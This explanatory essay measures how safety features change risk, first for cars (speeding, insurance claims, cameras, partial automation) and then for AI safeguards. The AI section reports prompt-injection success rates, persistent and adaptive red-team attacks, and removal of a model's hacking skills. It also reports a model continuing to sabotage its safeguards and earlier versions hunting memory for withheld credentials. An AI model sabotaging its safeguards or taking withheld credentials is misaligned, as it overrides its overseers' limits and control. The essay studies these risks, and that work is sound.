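Deaths and injuries are rare, so some researchers measure risky driving directly. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* (2023) matched the speeding tickets that Israeli police issued in 2018 to the country's car records. The data covered 2.6 million cars of 6,318 models, counting each combination of brand, engine, equipment and so on as a separate model. The study examined three systems that warn drivers when they drift out of their lane, get too close to the vehicle ahead, or come near a pedestrian or cyclist.

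Car models with one of these systems had about 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than similar models without it. The researchers then added parking tickets to the analysis as a sign of drivers' willingness to break rules. The link to speeding held only for models with parking tickets, and it was stronger for models with more of them. The researchers concluded that the systems make drivers already prone to violations speed more.

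The study counts tickets per model, not per driver, so it can't show that the people who parked illegally were the ones who sped. Popular models also get more tickets of both kinds because there are more of them on the road. The researchers adjusted for the number of cars, but if that adjustment was imperfect, their measure of "proneness" partly reflects popularity. They also didn't adjust for a car's age or engine power, and new, fast cars are more likely to have the latest warnings.

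Even if the systems do cause speeding, these figures don't give a value for *b*. There was only about one speeding ticket for every 20 cars on average, and a warning could prevent more harm than a small increase in speeding causes. Estimating *b* would require crash data.

### What size of offset fits the records

| Evidence | Offset fraction *b* it implies |
|---|---|
| Peltzman, US totals | About 1 |
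| Crandall and Graham, US totals | Above 0, well below 1 |
| Cohen and Einav, state belt laws | No clear offset, but a large one is possible |
| Winston and colleagues, airbags | 0 or 0.5, depending on the benchmark, with a very wide margin |
| Sobel and Nesbit, NASCAR | About 0.2 |
| Potter, Formula One | About 1 |

The offset for ordinary drivers seems most likely to be between 0 and about 0.5, although the data don't exclude a higher value. Peltzman's is the only estimate of a full offset on public roads, and he no longer defends it.

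A reward for speed probably raises *b*. A racing driver can win by taking a gap that a commuter has no reason to take, and the Munich taxi drivers could reach their next fare sooner. But reward can't be the whole explanation, since NASCAR drivers also want to win, and riskier driving offset only about a fifth of their protection. Fear of death may have held Formula One drivers back more in the 1960s, which would put them further from the ceiling in Trammell's model, the point where extra speed stops being worth having. Hedlund's condition that people must notice a protection may matter too, though none of these studies varied it separately.

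The offset is also larger when it includes people the device doesn't protect. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that 80% of the harm a car does falls on its occupants and 20% on people outside. Using the NASCAR figures, a device that makes each crash 10% less harmful to occupants should cut total harm by 8%. If drivers then crash 2% more often, total harm falls by only 6.2%. This raises *b* from 0.18 for the occupants alone to 0.23 for everyone.

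## Crash and insurance records of cars with driver assistance packages

Researchers can find out whether automatic braking reduces insurance claims without knowing *b*. If the brakes make drivers careless, the resulting crashes appear in the same records as the crashes the brakes fail to prevent, so the records show the safeguard's effect after any compensation. It is harder to tell which feature produced the effect, because carmakers sell many features together.

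### Six Mazda packages

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a non-profit, collects claims data from American insurers. Its *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) compares Mazdas that had one of six packages of features with Mazdas that had none of them. The data were equivalent to 11.3 million cars insured for a year each. HLDI calls the packages bundles, but apart from adaptive cruise control they contain only safety features.

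Each package in the table includes everything in the one above it. The claims are for damage that insured drivers did to other people's vehicles and property. The last column shows how much something else in the car would have to raise claims to cancel the reduction.

| Package | What it adds | Change in property damage claims | Rise that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Automatic emergency braking, collision warning | −13% | 15% |
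| B | Adaptive cruise control, lane departure warning, automatic high beams | −16% | 19% |
| C | Steering that corrects a drift out of the lane | −19% | 23% |
| D | Braking for pedestrians | −30% | 43% |
| E | Driver attention alert | −23% | 30% |
| F | Automatic braking in reverse | −39% | 64% |

The fullest package did less well on other measures. Claims for damage to the insured car were 17% lower, and claims for injuries to people outside it were 21% lower, though the latter difference was not statistically significant.

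The steps between rows don't show the effect of each added feature, because Mazda was improving its older features at the same time. For example, cars with package D had better emergency braking than cars with package C, and not only for pedestrians. The last step is large because automatic braking in reverse prevents many of the parking-lot bumps that make up most insurance claims, according to *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026), a release from HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. A 39% cut in claims therefore doesn't imply an equal cut in serious harm.

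The driver attention alert brought no further reduction. It estimates tiredness partly from a road-facing camera, and only after about 20 minutes of driving at 41 to 86 mph, so it may have activated too rarely to have an effect. It seems unlikely to have made driving worse, so the apparent drop in benefit from 30% to 23% probably reflects chance or differences between owners.

HLDI's analysts adjusted for each car's model and year, where its owner kept it, and the driver's age, sex and marital status. They could not adjust for how cautious the owner was, the same selection problem that affected the airbag studies. They also found that cars that display recognised traffic signs to the driver had 6% more property damage claims than similar cars without the feature, a statistically significant difference. Showing drivers the speed limit seems unlikely to cause crashes, so unmeasured differences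 may explain the 6%. If so, an effect of that size could account for a good part of package A's 13% but not for most of package F's 39%.

The evidence on the newer packages is also limited because pedestrian braking became standard in 2019, leaving few recent Mazdas without it for comparison. For damage to the insured car, the estimated reduction with package D is 16%, with a plausible range of 7% to 25%.

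### How harmful the screen would have to be

Suppose a new car has package F and a large touchscreen, and its predecessor had neither. The package reduces property damage claims to 0.61 of their former level. The touchscreen and everything else new in the car would have to multiply claims by 1/0.61, or 1.64, to cancel that reduction. For package A, the multiplier would be 1/0.87, or 1.15.

The invented 15% hazard from the earlier examples would therefore cancel the whole benefit of Mazda's basic package. A car with the fullest package and the same screen would still have 30% fewer claims than a car with neither. The 39% is a single measurement of the formula's entire product, c·s·(1 − b), with harm counted in property damage claims.

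The 64% is a limit on how much harm the screen could do before it cancelled the package's benefit, not a measurement of the harm it does. HLDI compared cars of the same model and year. If those cars had the same screen with or without the package, the result would be 39% whether the screen was harmless or doubled crashes. If the cars with the package tended to have bigger screens, the 39% already includes any extra harm those screens did.

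The margin is much thinner for injuries. If the 21% reduction in injury claims is accurate, a 27% rise would cancel it, but the data are also compatible with no reduction, in which case any added hazard would leave people worse off. Mazda may also be a favourable case, because the Mazda 3 that did best in the Swiss usability test had a rotary controller, so its drivers may have faced less of the hazard than drivers who have to use a touchscreen for everything.

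The only display in the study's results is the head-up display, which projects speed and directions onto the windscreen. Cars with one had 3% to 9% fewer claims, depending on the type of claim. HLDI suggests that drivers with a head-up display look down less often at the instruments and centre screen. That fits the simulator evidence on glances, although people who pay extra for a head-up display may also drive differently.

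### Looking for the screen in crash records

There seems to be no published crash-record study that isolates the effect of dashboard screens, though some press reports imply that insurers know it. Kiplinger's *If Cars With Touchscreens Are Unsafe at Any Speed* quotes an insurance broker who says the industry has data linking screens to more accidents. KTVZ's *Are vehicle touchscreens safe or a distraction?* says the insurer State Farm reported a 45% increase in distracted driving claims for vehicles with advanced infotainment systems.

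Even if the 45% figure is right, it is weak evidence. Cars with advanced infotainment tend to be newer and more expensive, and different people drive them. The figure also covers only claims attributed to distraction. If those were a tenth of all claims (a share invented for illustration), a 45% rise in them would add 4.5% to the total.

Police reports are unlikely to show how often drivers crash while adjusting the heating, because officers seldom learn what a driver was looking at. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared reports with data from safe-driving apps on drivers' phones. The apps recorded phone use in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, while police had noted it in under 1% of the same crashes. Phone apps can't detect a driver using the dashboard controls, so measuring those crashes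 would take logs from the cars themselves, matched to crash reports.

### When the screen carries the protection

Reversing cameras are the one case in which crash records show a benefit that depends on a screen. Cicchino (2017), in *Effects of rearview cameras and rear parking sensors on police-reported backing crashes*, used police reports from 22 American states to compare cars whose buyers had chosen an optional camera with the same models without one. The cameras cut backing crashes by 17%. The reduction was 36% for drivers aged 70 and over, who often find it hard to turn their heads, and 16% for younger drivers, although this difference could be due to chance.

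A rearview camera helps only if the driver looks at it and reacts. In *Real-world effects of rear automatic braking and other backing assistance systems*, Cicchino (2019) compared General Motors cars with different combinations of backing aids. Backing crash rates were 5% lower with a camera alone, which was not statistically significant, 42% lower with a camera and parking sensors, and 78% lower with automatic braking added. Automatic braking therefore prevented about 62% of the crashes that remained with cameras and sensors, without relying entirely on the driver's response.

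Most of the crashes in the 2017 study involved one vehicle backing into another, according to IIHS's *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016). The American camera requirement was instead meant to stop drivers from reversing over people, especially small children. These collisions are uncommon but severe. Fildes, Keall and Newstead's *Backover Collisions and the Effectiveness of Reversing Cameras* puts them at about 10% of reported pedestrian injuries in Australia and reports that 7.4% were fatal in international data.

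A recent study of American children reports a far larger improvement than 17%. Kids and Car Safety's *Backup camera mandate linked to sharp drop in child backover deaths* describes the study, which compared the years before and after May 2018, when cameras became mandatory in all new vehicles. It used records of 71 patients from one children's trauma centre and public reports of 28 children in nearby counties. The yearly rate of backover injuries fell by about two thirds, the share that were severe fell by almost half, and publicly reported deaths fell by 78%.

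The cameras probably don't explain all of the 78% fall. According to Gulfshore Business' *Backup Cameras Save Kids' Lives, Study Says*, the children were under five and the records ran from 2011 to 2024, so 71 patients is about five a year. With numbers that small, the fall could mean nine deaths becoming two. The rule also applied only to new vehicles, and the average vehicle on American roads is nearly 13 years old, according to Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*. Many cars already had cameras before 2018, so the change was gradual, and parking sensors and automatic braking in reverse were spreading over the same years. Still, a camera shows a toddler standing right behind the bumper and a mirror doesn't, so the effect on these collisions could well be larger than the effect on collisions with parked cars.

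The benefit is large for backing crashes, but these are a small share of all crashes. If they caused 5% of the harm a car does (another invented figure), a 17% cut would remove less than 1% of the total. That is less than even the low estimate of 2% for the hazard of using a touchscreen while driving.

### Partial automation and what came with it

Partial automation is a more difficult case because carmakers sell it alongside crash avoidance features, and buyers sometimes mistake it for one. In *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) tested whether it prevents crashes that automatic braking and lane departure prevention do not. She studied ProPILOT Assist on 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and Driving Assistant Plus on 2013–17 BMWs and Minis. Both systems require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

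She took crashes from police reports in 17 states and estimated the cars' mileage from odometer readings. She counted only crashes that partial automation might prevent, in which the car hit the vehicle ahead or drifted out of its lane. The main comparison covered motorways, where the makers intend people to use these systems.

At first sight the Nissan results are excellent. Compared with Rogues that had no front crash prevention, the rate of rear-end crashes on motorways was:

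- 49% lower with automatic emergency braking;
- 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well;
- 62% lower with ProPILOT Assist, which adds steering to both.

Rogues with ProPILOT had 26% fewer rear-end crashes on motorways than Rogues with automatic braking alone. Cicchino then repeated the comparison on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less and found 43% fewer. If the system were preventing the crashes, the gap should have almost disappeared on these roads, because few owners would switch it on there and below 37 mph it steers only when there is another vehicle to follow.

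Something else about those cars or their owners must have caused at least part of the difference. Better headlights may be one cause. Rogues of those years had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, according to IIHS (2024), and cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better ones. The crash data fit this explanation. Cars with ProPILOT had 25% fewer lane departure crashes on motorways than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but 43% fewer in the dark.

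Better headlights can't explain everything, though. They cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, but they should make little difference to rear-end crashes, because the car in front has tail lights. The people who paid for the optional system may also have been more careful drivers.

The system may also be better than the comparison suggests, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ordinary owners drive half their miles on slow roads and half on motorways, while ProPILOT buyers drive 30% on slow roads and 70% on motorways. The buyers would then have 40% fewer slow-road crashes per mile of total driving, without driving any better. They would also be expected to have 40% more motorway crashes, so a motorway crash rate 26% lower would be a real and fairly large improvement. The slow-road comparison therefore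 cannot prove that the system does nothing. Cicchino concludes only that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes.

The BMW data had a different fault, because drivers who bought adaptive cruise control also got better automatic braking, which used a camera as well as radar. On some models, automatic braking worked only up to 35 mph without adaptive cruise control and at any speed with it. In an earlier HLDI analysis, BMWs with automatic braking had 13% fewer property damage claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. The better braking, rather than the cruise control, may explain the difference, so Cicchino excluded BMW's rear-end crashes. Cars with partial automation had 11% fewer lane departure crashes than cars with lane departure prevention alone, but the plausible range ran from 32% fewer to 17% more.

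In both cases the data recorded one feature, but the cars differed in several. More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the features' combined effect without separating out the effect of the recorded one. Detecting this problem requires a comparison in which the suspected cause is absent, such as crashes on slow roads or in daylight.

### How much partial automation could prevent

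The Nissan records also show that a safety feature's overall benefit depends on the share of crashes it addresses. Automatic braking cut the Rogue's rear-end crashes on motorways by 49%, yet HLDI found only 8% fewer property damage claims for the same cars. Much of the gap probably exists because most claims come from other kinds of crash. If automatic braking worked equally well on all roads, the 8% reduction would imply that rear-end crashes the Rogue caused make up about a sixth of those claims.

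Partial automation could address an even smaller share of crashes. Cicchino reports that only 6% of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintentional lane departures on interstate motorways. Even a perfect system could prevent at most 3% of all crashes if drivers used it for half their distance on those roads. Many drivers use such systems less. In a trial of Volvo's version, drivers used it for an average of 8% to 20% of motorway miles, depending on the software. Insurance claims show no benefit, but with so few crashes to prevent, they would show none even if the system worked fairly well.

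Other studies found mixed results. Cicchino cites a comparison of General Motors cars with and without Super Cruise, the company's partial automation system, that found no meaningful difference in crash risk. But a study of Cadillac drivers found that hard braking was less common with Super Cruise on than during manual driving in similar conditions. Adaptive cruise control is also associated with longer following distances and less tailgating. The Nissan and BMW systems were early designs, and newer ones may do better.

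### Reminders to pay attention

The safeguard paired with partial automation is a system that detects when drivers stop watching the road. Some cars do this only through the steering wheel. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvos with such a system to 29 commuters near Boston for four weeks each, filmed them driving, and recorded how often they held a phone, used the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or took both hands off the wheel.

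Volvo updated the software twice during the trial, which divided the drivers into three groups. In the two earlier groups, drivers using partial automation were more likely to be distracted or have their hands off the wheel in the second fortnight than in the first. Short experiments miss this slow adaptation. The third group had stronger reminders, with a warning that turned from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones. From the start, its drivers were distracted or had their hands off the wheel at a high rate when the system was on.

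These results don't show that the stronger reminders made people behave worse, because the third group differed in other ways. The researchers emphasised the benefits of the automation when training this group, whereas they had told the earlier groups about its limits. They had also changed the recruitment rules, and the group had only nine people. These nine spent 22.6% of all their motorway driving time, with or without automation, on distracting tasks, compared with 13.4% and 11.8% in the other groups, so they may simply have been people who use their phones a lot.

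Steering-wheel reminders might not help much because the sensor detects force on the wheel, which a driver can apply with one hand while reading a message on a phone in the other. Mazda's attention alert doesn't track the driver's eyes either. We therefore can't infer much from either result about the eye-tracking systems that Euro NCAP rewards. Claims data for cars with and without those systems would be useful.

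In 2026, IIHS still doubted that partial automation, which combines adaptive cruise control and lane centring, makes driving safer. Jessica Jermakian, who runs its vehicle research, told Motor1 that "we don't see a benefit from that type of technology" and that people using it are more likely to be distracted.

Her two observations could be connected in two ways. The steering and speed control may prevent some crashes while distraction causes about as many, so that *b* is close to 1. Or the system may prevent very few crashes, and the distraction may happen mostly when the road is quiet and do little damage. Crash totals look the same in both cases, but better driver monitoring would produce a real safety gain in the first and hardly any in the second.

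### What 98 million cars can measure

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) uses a much larger set of records. PARTS is a partnership between NHTSA and carmakers, nine of which supplied equipment lists for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. The researchers matched these lists with police reports from 16 states. About 7.7 million of the vehicles appeared in the reports, and roughly 1.1 million of those had been in a type of crash relevant to the study.

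They looked only at cars that had crashed, and asked what share had the feature and whether that share was higher in some conditions than in others. They did not calculate how often equipped and unequipped cars crash. Among cars that ran into the vehicle ahead, for example, those with automatic braking made up an unusually large share on curves, on snow and ice, and when the driver was older. For comparison, they ran the same calculation on cars that had been hit from behind, since a car's own automatic braking should have little effect on those crashes.

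The share can be high even if the brakes work in those conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all cars have automatic braking, and that it prevents half of rear-end crashes on dry roads and a quarter on ice.

| Road | Crashes by cars without braking | Crashes by cars with braking | Share of crashed cars with braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Ice | 100 | 75 | 43% |

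Cars with automatic braking are overrepresented in crashes on ice, although the braking still prevents a quarter of their crashes there. PARTS also divides each share by the average across all conditions, which removes the overall effect. The relative share would be 1 in every condition whether automatic braking prevented half of crashes in each or none. PARTS therefore describes the study as "not a direct examination of effectiveness".

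PARTS had used a different calculation in 2025 to estimate the effectiveness of automatic braking. The researchers divided the number of cars that had hit the car ahead by the number that another car had hit from behind, which served as a measure of how much the cars were on the road. This ratio was 49% lower for cars with automatic braking than for cars without it, close to the Rogue's result on motorways. The method would overstate the benefit if sudden automatic stops caused more cars to be hit from behind, but PARTS says later work using mileage supported the choice of comparison.

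The 2025 estimates also varied with age, from a 52% reduction for drivers under 25 to 35% for those aged 75 and over. So older drivers are probably overrepresented in the 2026 data because automatic braking helps them less than it helps others, not because it puts them in more danger. As in the other studies, the researchers knew which features each car had, but not whether the driver had switched them off.

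## Developers' tests of AI models with and without safeguards

Unlike the PARTS researchers, an AI developer testing a safeguard always knows whether it was on, because the developer turns it on and off. The developer runs the same attacks or harmful requests on the same model with the safeguard off and then on, and compares how often they succeed. If attacks succeed 10% of the time without the safeguard and 2% of the time with it, the safeguard stops 80% of the attacks that would have worked, so the engineering effect *s* is 0.8 for those attacks. Selection can't distort the result as it does in crash records, because nobody chose which version to use.

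But the test has no users who might grow careless, so it can't measure the offset fraction *b*. It also can't measure the added hazard *a*, because both runs use the new model.

Testing a model without a safeguard sometimes shows that the safeguard has no measurable benefit. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, used to add a reminder to the files it read, telling the model to consider whether their contents were malicious. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 4.8, the reminder no longer measurably helped any model in Claude Code, so the company removed it.

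### Prompt injection in four Claude models

The same card has prompt injection results for four models in three settings: writing code, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and browsing the web. The safeguards include probes, small detectors that monitor a model's internal activity. The table gives the share of single attack attempts that succeeded against the models when they reasoned before acting, first without the safeguards and then with them.

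| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% → 3.0% | 12.0% → 6.2% | 50.7% → 23.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0.3% | 5.9% → 2.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2.3% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.6% | 40.0% → 4.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.0% → 2.1% | 7.1% → 5.1% | 31.5% → 0.5% |

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that Opus 4.8 is somewhat less robust to attacks than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in several settings, but says that applying the safeguards "closes the gap between the models in practice". When both models have the safeguards on, the gap closes only in browsing. Attacks succeed against Opus 4.8 about five times as often as against Opus 4.7 in coding, and about eight times as often in computer use. The coding gap closes only if Opus 4.8 with safeguards (2.1%) is compared to Opus 4.7 without them (2.3%). But Anthropic applies safeguard probes by default in most of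 its agent products, so a customer who upgraded probably already had them with Opus 4.7.

Anthropic acknowledges a "slight regression" in coding, and thinks Opus 4.8 better balances resisting attacks with avoiding false alarms. That may be right, but it doesn't mean the gap has closed.

Even the browsing result probably makes Opus 4.8 look more resistant to attack than it is. Anthropic worked with professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, so the attacks suit that model best. Anthropic then tried the same attacks on the other models.

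An attack success rate depends on both the attacks and the model. Almost no attacks from Anthropic's previous browser test worked on Opus 4.8, but 31.5% of those in the new test succeeded when its safeguards were off. The coding test also used a newly trained attacker, and Anthropic warns against comparing the coding results with those in earlier system cards. The rates in successive cards therefore can't be read as a trend.

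How much the safeguards help also depends on how persistent the attacker is. In coding, the safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts against Opus 4.8 by 70%. When the attacker had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, the safeguards cut the share of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once by only 35%, from 57.5% to 37.5%. In computer use, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios without the safeguards and 8 with them, which is no real difference.

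The successful attempts were concentrated in a minority of scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 2.1% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in almost 99% of scenarios, not 37.5%. In most scenarios, no attempt succeeded, while in the other 15, more than 5% of attempts succeeded on average. A company whose agent resembles one of those 15 faces much more risk than the overall average suggests.

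Attackers who study a particular defence succeed even more often. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although attacks had rarely succeeded in most of the defences' original evaluations, with rates near zero. A low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

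### Comparing companies

Gray Swan, a security company that runs public red-teaming competitions, has tested several developers' models on the same attacks. It built its benchmark with the British and American government AI institutes and model developers, from 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

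- 1.0% for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026;
- 4.8% for Opus 5;
- 6.5% for Fable 5, released in June 2026;
- 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another company;
- 24% to 53% for most of the other companies' models.

Gray Swan ran the Claude models without their prompt injection safeguards but with their general filters on. Anthropic understands that the other models ran in their public versions, possibly with their own safeguards. If anything, this puts Claude at a disadvantage. The comparison ranks products but doesn't give a value of *s* for any company, because nobody switched off the other companies' safeguards.

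When the general filters detect a risky cybersecurity or biology request, they pass it to the older Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This happened in 60% of Fable 5's test runs, so the test largely measured Opus 4.8. In ordinary use, it happens in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A session isn't the same thing as a test run, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the benchmark involves far more security-related work than ordinary use does.

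Switching to the older model made little difference in this case. Attacks on Fable 5 succeeded 1.13% of the time when the older model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 0.06% and 0.07%, based on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

### Removing hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the model's weights. This was meant to reduce the model's abilities, whereas a filter leaves them intact and tries to block their misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%.

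Training added 57.2 points to the new model's hacking ability, and the safeguard removed 9.5 of them, about a sixth. The released model scores 10% lower than the same model without the safeguard, but 2.4 times as high as the older product. A headline about cutting hacking skills describes only the first comparison.

These scores don't measure harm, which depends on how many people attempt attacks, which targets they choose, whether defenders fix the flaws first, and how much damage a successful attack does. Harm can also rise out of proportion to ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a damaging attack takes four steps and that each step succeeds as often as a task in Moonshot's test. Kimi K3 would then complete 1% of attacks, K3.1 Pro without the safeguard 67%, and the released version 43%. The released version would be about 35 times as likely as Kimi K3 to complete an attack, and the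 safeguard would remove more than a third of the increase, compared with a sixth of the increase in test scores.

On the other hand, the release might add very little harm if attackers already have something as good. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have been a better hacking tool than that model, but with them it is slightly worse. This fits Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of freely available models. Existing open models are also the kind of baseline that Raman and colleagues warn about.

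An outside test of the older Kimi K3 shows why having safeguards on or off matters less for open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint evaluation by the two government institutes. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. Moonshot's 33.3% comes from a different test, so the similarity is a coincidence. But Kimi K3 didn't manage to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 tasks involving flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the most capable comparison models did so in an average of 20.

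The institutes tested the American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, so those scores overstate what an ordinary customer can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its filters, so the score without safeguards is the one that matters. Removing material from the training data should be harder to undo, because an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge, but further training could restore at least some of it.

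### The best-aligned model with the greatest risk

A better-aligned model can also pose more risk than its predecessor, even with its safeguards in place. *Alignment* means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but also believes that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released.

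The alignment claim rests on tests comparing Mythos Preview with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Rates of successful misuse in adversarial testing and of behaviours related to deception both fell by more than half, and the new model refused no more harmless requests. But when outside testers gave it a record in which it had apparently already begun to sabotage its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

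Anthropic explains how both claims can be true by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide. Clients hire a seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the guide can take them to more dangerous parts of the mountain, so they may be in more danger than a careless novice's clients. As in Cappelen and colleagues' argument, better protection comes with a more dangerous route, but the guide, unlike their climber, isn't certain to fall.

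Anthropic gives three reasons why greater ability raises the risk:

- a capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or a misunderstanding;
- it often solves problems in ways that an average user finds hard to follow, which makes casual oversight more difficult;
- people have good reason to give it more autonomy and watch it less closely.

Under the net-effect formula, modest increases in use and in damage per failure can outweigh the improvement in alignment. If better alignment would halve the harm per task with nothing else changed (c·s = 0.5 and b = 0), the old and new models pose equal risk when (1 + g)(1 + a) = 2. If people use the new model for 50% more work and the average failure does 40% more damage, R is 1.5 × 1.4 × 0.5 = 1.05, slightly more risk than with the old model. If they also supervise it less and lose a fifth of the protection as a result, R rises to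 1.26. The 0.5 roughly matches the card's figures on deception, but the other numbers are invented.

The two claims are therefore compatible, and the second is plausible. But outsiders can't use the formula to confirm it, because Anthropic gives no figure for how much more damage a failure does or how much more work people hand over. The company reports a "few dozen significant incidents" during internal use, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. Without knowing how much employees used those versions, or how many incidents Opus 4.6 caused, outsiders can't calculate a change in risk from that count.

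A very capable model might be more dangerous than a weaker one even on an easy task. For example, earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes got past an obstacle by searching a computer's memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. A weaker model would have been stuck. The guide comparison leaves out this risk because it puts the danger in the route, which implies that the seasoned guide is safer than the novice on an easy hill. Keeping a new model on its predecessor's tasks would remove the extra exposure, but not this part of the added hazard.

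Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In the formula's terms, R is above 1, but the base risk is small. Whether the new risk is acceptable depends on the size of that base and on the model's benefits, and R includes neither. Anthropic thought the model's value for defending computer systems justified the risk, and released it only to a limited group.

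### What safety frameworks compare

Anthropic made that decision under its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a *safety framework*, a document in which a developer sets out how it will assess severe risks and what safeguards they require. For misalignment, the company separately estimates the chance that a model attempts something harmful and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Separating them is sensible because better training affects the first and better monitoring affects the second. But Anthropic gives its conclusions in words, so no one could calculate *s* from them. For example, it claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic harm from customers' use of models with certain kinds of misalignment is unlikely compared with harm from internal use and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

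The policy's main test is whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough. This test doesn't compare the release with the older product or with the same model without safeguards, so a release can increase risk and still pass, as Mythos Preview did.

Anthropic also compares each major release with its most recent published risk assessment. It concluded that Opus 4.8 didn't raise misalignment risk above the level it had assessed for Mythos Preview, and separately examined the added dangers of general access. But Mythos Preview was a more capable model that few people could use, while most customers were upgrading from Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 could therefore have met this test even if it were considerably riskier than Opus 4.7.

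Anthropic's baseline can also change, which is the problem Raman and colleagues describe. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the higher rating to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, not to a fault in one model. Fable 5.1 went on general sale under the new rating.

One of the policy's thresholds avoids the problem by fixing the baseline. It concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, and depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the standard doesn't loosen as newer models spread. However, the threshold measures only what the model can do and doesn't account for what its safeguards prevent. If Anthropic decides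 that its safeguards keep the risk low anyway, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. That saves effort, but Anthropic would then measure *a* less carefully in cases where the argument for release depends on *s*.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. OpenAI may deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field only if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk and OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

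Of these rules, the EU code's "similarly safe or safer" test comes closest to checking whether R is below 1, but it doesn't prohibit releasing a model that fails.

### Do safety scores just track ability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues objected that a developer's safety scores might improve from one release to the next simply because its models are getting better at everything. For each of dozens of models, they combined the results of general benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks tracked it. Many tracked it closely, so a developer could present gains in general capability as progress in safety. Safety results on dangerous knowledge worsened as capability rose, because more capable models contained more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

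Comparing the same model with a safeguard off and on largely avoids the objection, because its general ability is the same in both runs. Comparisons between successive models don't avoid it, but the newer cards contain some results that general ability can't explain. Opus 4.8 outperformed Opus 4.7 on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests, yet was more vulnerable to prompt injection in coding and computer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. But without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared in tests of coding and computer use.

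So these scores measure something besides ability, at least for one company's models. But a few counterexamples don't disprove a pattern found across dozens of models, and other safety scores may correlate more closely with ability.

A safety improvement is still valuable when it comes from greater ability. If a model notices injected instructions because it reasons better, its users are better protected. But it is a mistake to count that improvement and ignore the hazards that the same reasoning adds. A version of Opus 4.8 with reduced safety training met 73% of the success criteria in a simulated voter-suppression campaign, compared with 57% for the equivalent version of Opus 4.7. The fully trained models refused essentially from the start. The hazard therefore grew while the refusal score stayed the same, because anyone who got past the refusals would have had a more capable tool.

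### From a tested part to a product in use

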